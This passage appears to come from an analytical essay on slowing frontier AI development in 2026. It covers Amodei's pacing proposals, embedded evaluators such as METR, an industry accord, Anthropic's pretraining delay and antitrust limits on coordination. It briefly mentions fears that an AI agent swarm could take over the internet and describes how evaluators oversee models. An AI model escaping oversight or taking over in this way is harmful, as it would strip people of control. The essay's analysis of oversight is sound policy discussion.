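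The letter committed no company to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed it partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Such common knowledge could help if developers are willing to slow down only when they expect their rivals to do the same.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's, no better behaved but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

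- each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step, employee-like access for evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that such access was a great idea and "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who runs rival developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right but promised nothing. Neither Amodei nor Altman promised to keep to any particular speed. Starting with evaluators still makes sense, because secret progress undermines pacing in the model.

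On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the job of verification, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The commentary site AI Central, in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), notes that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It also argues that every signatory already had such controls and had publicly called for stricter ones. If so, signing cost them almost nothing, which makes the accord weak evidence of how they will behave when restraint is expensive. (Nor does it limit speed, which was Gan's criticism of it.)

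### What evaluators can see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked under several sets of terms this year. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that they can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for material such as customer data and details of model architecture. As described, these terms are close to what Amodei promised.

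The public learned less from METR's 5 November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that report came from an older, separate arrangement that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publication risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

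His argument is somewhat persuasive. A rival that learned how Anthropic had sped up could copy it, but a rival needs to know only Anthropic's pace to respond to it. METR did publish an estimate of that pace. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could also disagree publicly with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rivals still have to trust METR on all of these findings.

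OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The projects are reasonable, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR's first assignment covers a single training run. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI calls this a first phase. Its terms with Apollo are better than METR's June terms in one respect: OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

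Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. Even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed them, evaluators would learn less if employees were afraid to talk to them.

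Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another worry. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

### What they held back

OpenAI paused some training after the July attack. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models again in September, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It nevertheless released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

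Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In a statement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work. Smaller research projects are continuing and should make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

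Whether the delay is large depends on the comparison. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks late would lower a developer's one-in-three chance of winning the prize by two to three percentage points, which makes the delay more than symbolic. But if Anthropic really is moving at twice its former speed, it could stop completely for six weeks a year and still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as before. At the bottom of METR's range, it would make 1.15 times as much.

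The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches, 2026) questions how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The post also contains the best evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. So Anthropic probably did hold something back, but how much this slowed it down is much less certain, since it continued its commercial releases, with new models on 22 September and 9 November.

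An embedded evaluator could fairly easily confirm that a training run hasn't started, because this mostly takes access to schedules and computer logs. Judging whether a model is safe is harder. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators said that test results may be a poor guide to behaviour in other settings. Some promises are also harder to check. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it exempts safety research and decides for itself what counts as safety research.

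In November, OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and it invited other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If rivals published such figures promptly, they could compare their rates of progress and see sooner when one was speeding up. But the figures would be self-reported and would miss any gains made after pretraining.

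### Did one company's failure cost the others?

If AI developers share a stock of public trust, the Hugging Face attack should have harmed companies that had no part in it. Official responses covered the whole industry. The accord applies equally to all six signatories, and on 30 September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the FTC plans to compel testimony from executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

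However, the investigation is poor evidence that the companies share a reputation. It had been under way for weeks by then, and it concerns how the companies contained and disclosed a series of incidents involving AI agents, rather than a single attack. Anthropic had also had its own incidents, so a regulator that judged each company only on its own conduct would still have looked at both.

Investors don't seem to have lost confidence in the industry either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, in what UA.News calls the largest flotation in history. But it might have raised more without the events of July, and buyers may have judged that safety incidents don't reduce profits. Barnett and King had a better test for chemical firms because they could compare uninvolved companies' share prices with the market over many accidents. The equivalent for public trust would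 be surveys that asked about each developer separately before and after July.

Partly because of OpenAI's failure, Anthropic took on the burden of letting evaluators in. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and he gave the attack as one of his two reasons for the decision. But Anthropic accepted this burden voluntarily and hoped to gain from it. Developers' behavior therefore provides some support for the claim that they draw on a common stock of trust, but few measurements support it.

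### When slowing down together looks like a cartel

States can agree to catch less mackerel to manage a fishery, but companies that agree to produce less are usually breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning they don't ask whether it did any good. Under the other standard, the rule of reason, courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms.

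The legality of an agreement therefore depends largely on its form. A joint promise to slow capability development could count as a restriction of output, and a safety motive would be unlikely to make it lawful. A promise to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court. But this leaves out the common limit on speed, which reduced risk the most in Gan's model.

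Officials are not keen on an antitrust exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal. OpenAI takes a similar view of its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks seem to concern safety measures rather than a broader slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (2026). It is quite possible that companies need an exemption to agree on a slowdown but not to cooperate on safety measures.

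Clearer guidance is the least ambitious of the proposed remedies. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* (2026). The Justice Department is reportedly considering new ones, and it can already review a specific plan in advance. One possible model is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but guidance based on it might not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

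Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. It is reportedly now part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would help companies warn each other, but as described it wouldn't let them agree on how fast to develop AI.

Congress could also set the pace itself, so that companies would not have to agree on one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Under his plan, each frontier developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

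The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cooperate without a law or a contract, since each watches the other and chooses its own speed. Real companies might do the same without forming a conspiracy under the Sherman Act. But if they first announced publicly that each would slow down if the others did, a court might find that the announcements amounted to an agreement.

### The case against pacing

AI Central argues that the accord protects the companies that signed it. If its provisions became law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers and those that release their models openly would have to build the same apparatus from scratch. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology firms have raised similar doubts about an antitrust waiver. The criticism applies better to audits and committees than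 to limits on the pace of development, which would hold back the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. Showing that incumbents would profit from restraint is also not enough to discredit the accord, because voluntary cooperation, whether in a fishery or among AI developers, lasts only if its members do better by keeping to it. It is harder to determine how much of that profit would come from customers and excluded rivals rather than from a lower risk of disaster.

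Amodei accepts much of the argument about China. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and he wants to keep advanced chips from China while the others slow down. He says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. Waiting 90 days for each new model could use up far more if Chinese developers didn't wait too, although the rule would restrict only one use of the model. He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, which is easier to believe if the chip controls work.

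Others doubt that AI is moving fast enough to need a slowdown. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This doesn't directly contradict METR, whose estimate concerns capabilities at Anthropic. Naam says Anthropic has released much less data of this kind. But a developer that believed him would probably think the hazard was lower and have less reason to slow down.

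The last objection is that commercial pressure will defeat any pledge. OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), which is some evidence against this. Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. When Anthropic hires people who chose it for a particular safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the measure. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits that account, but OpenAI's terms two months later were much narrower. thezvi adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large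 technology companies as a complete solution.
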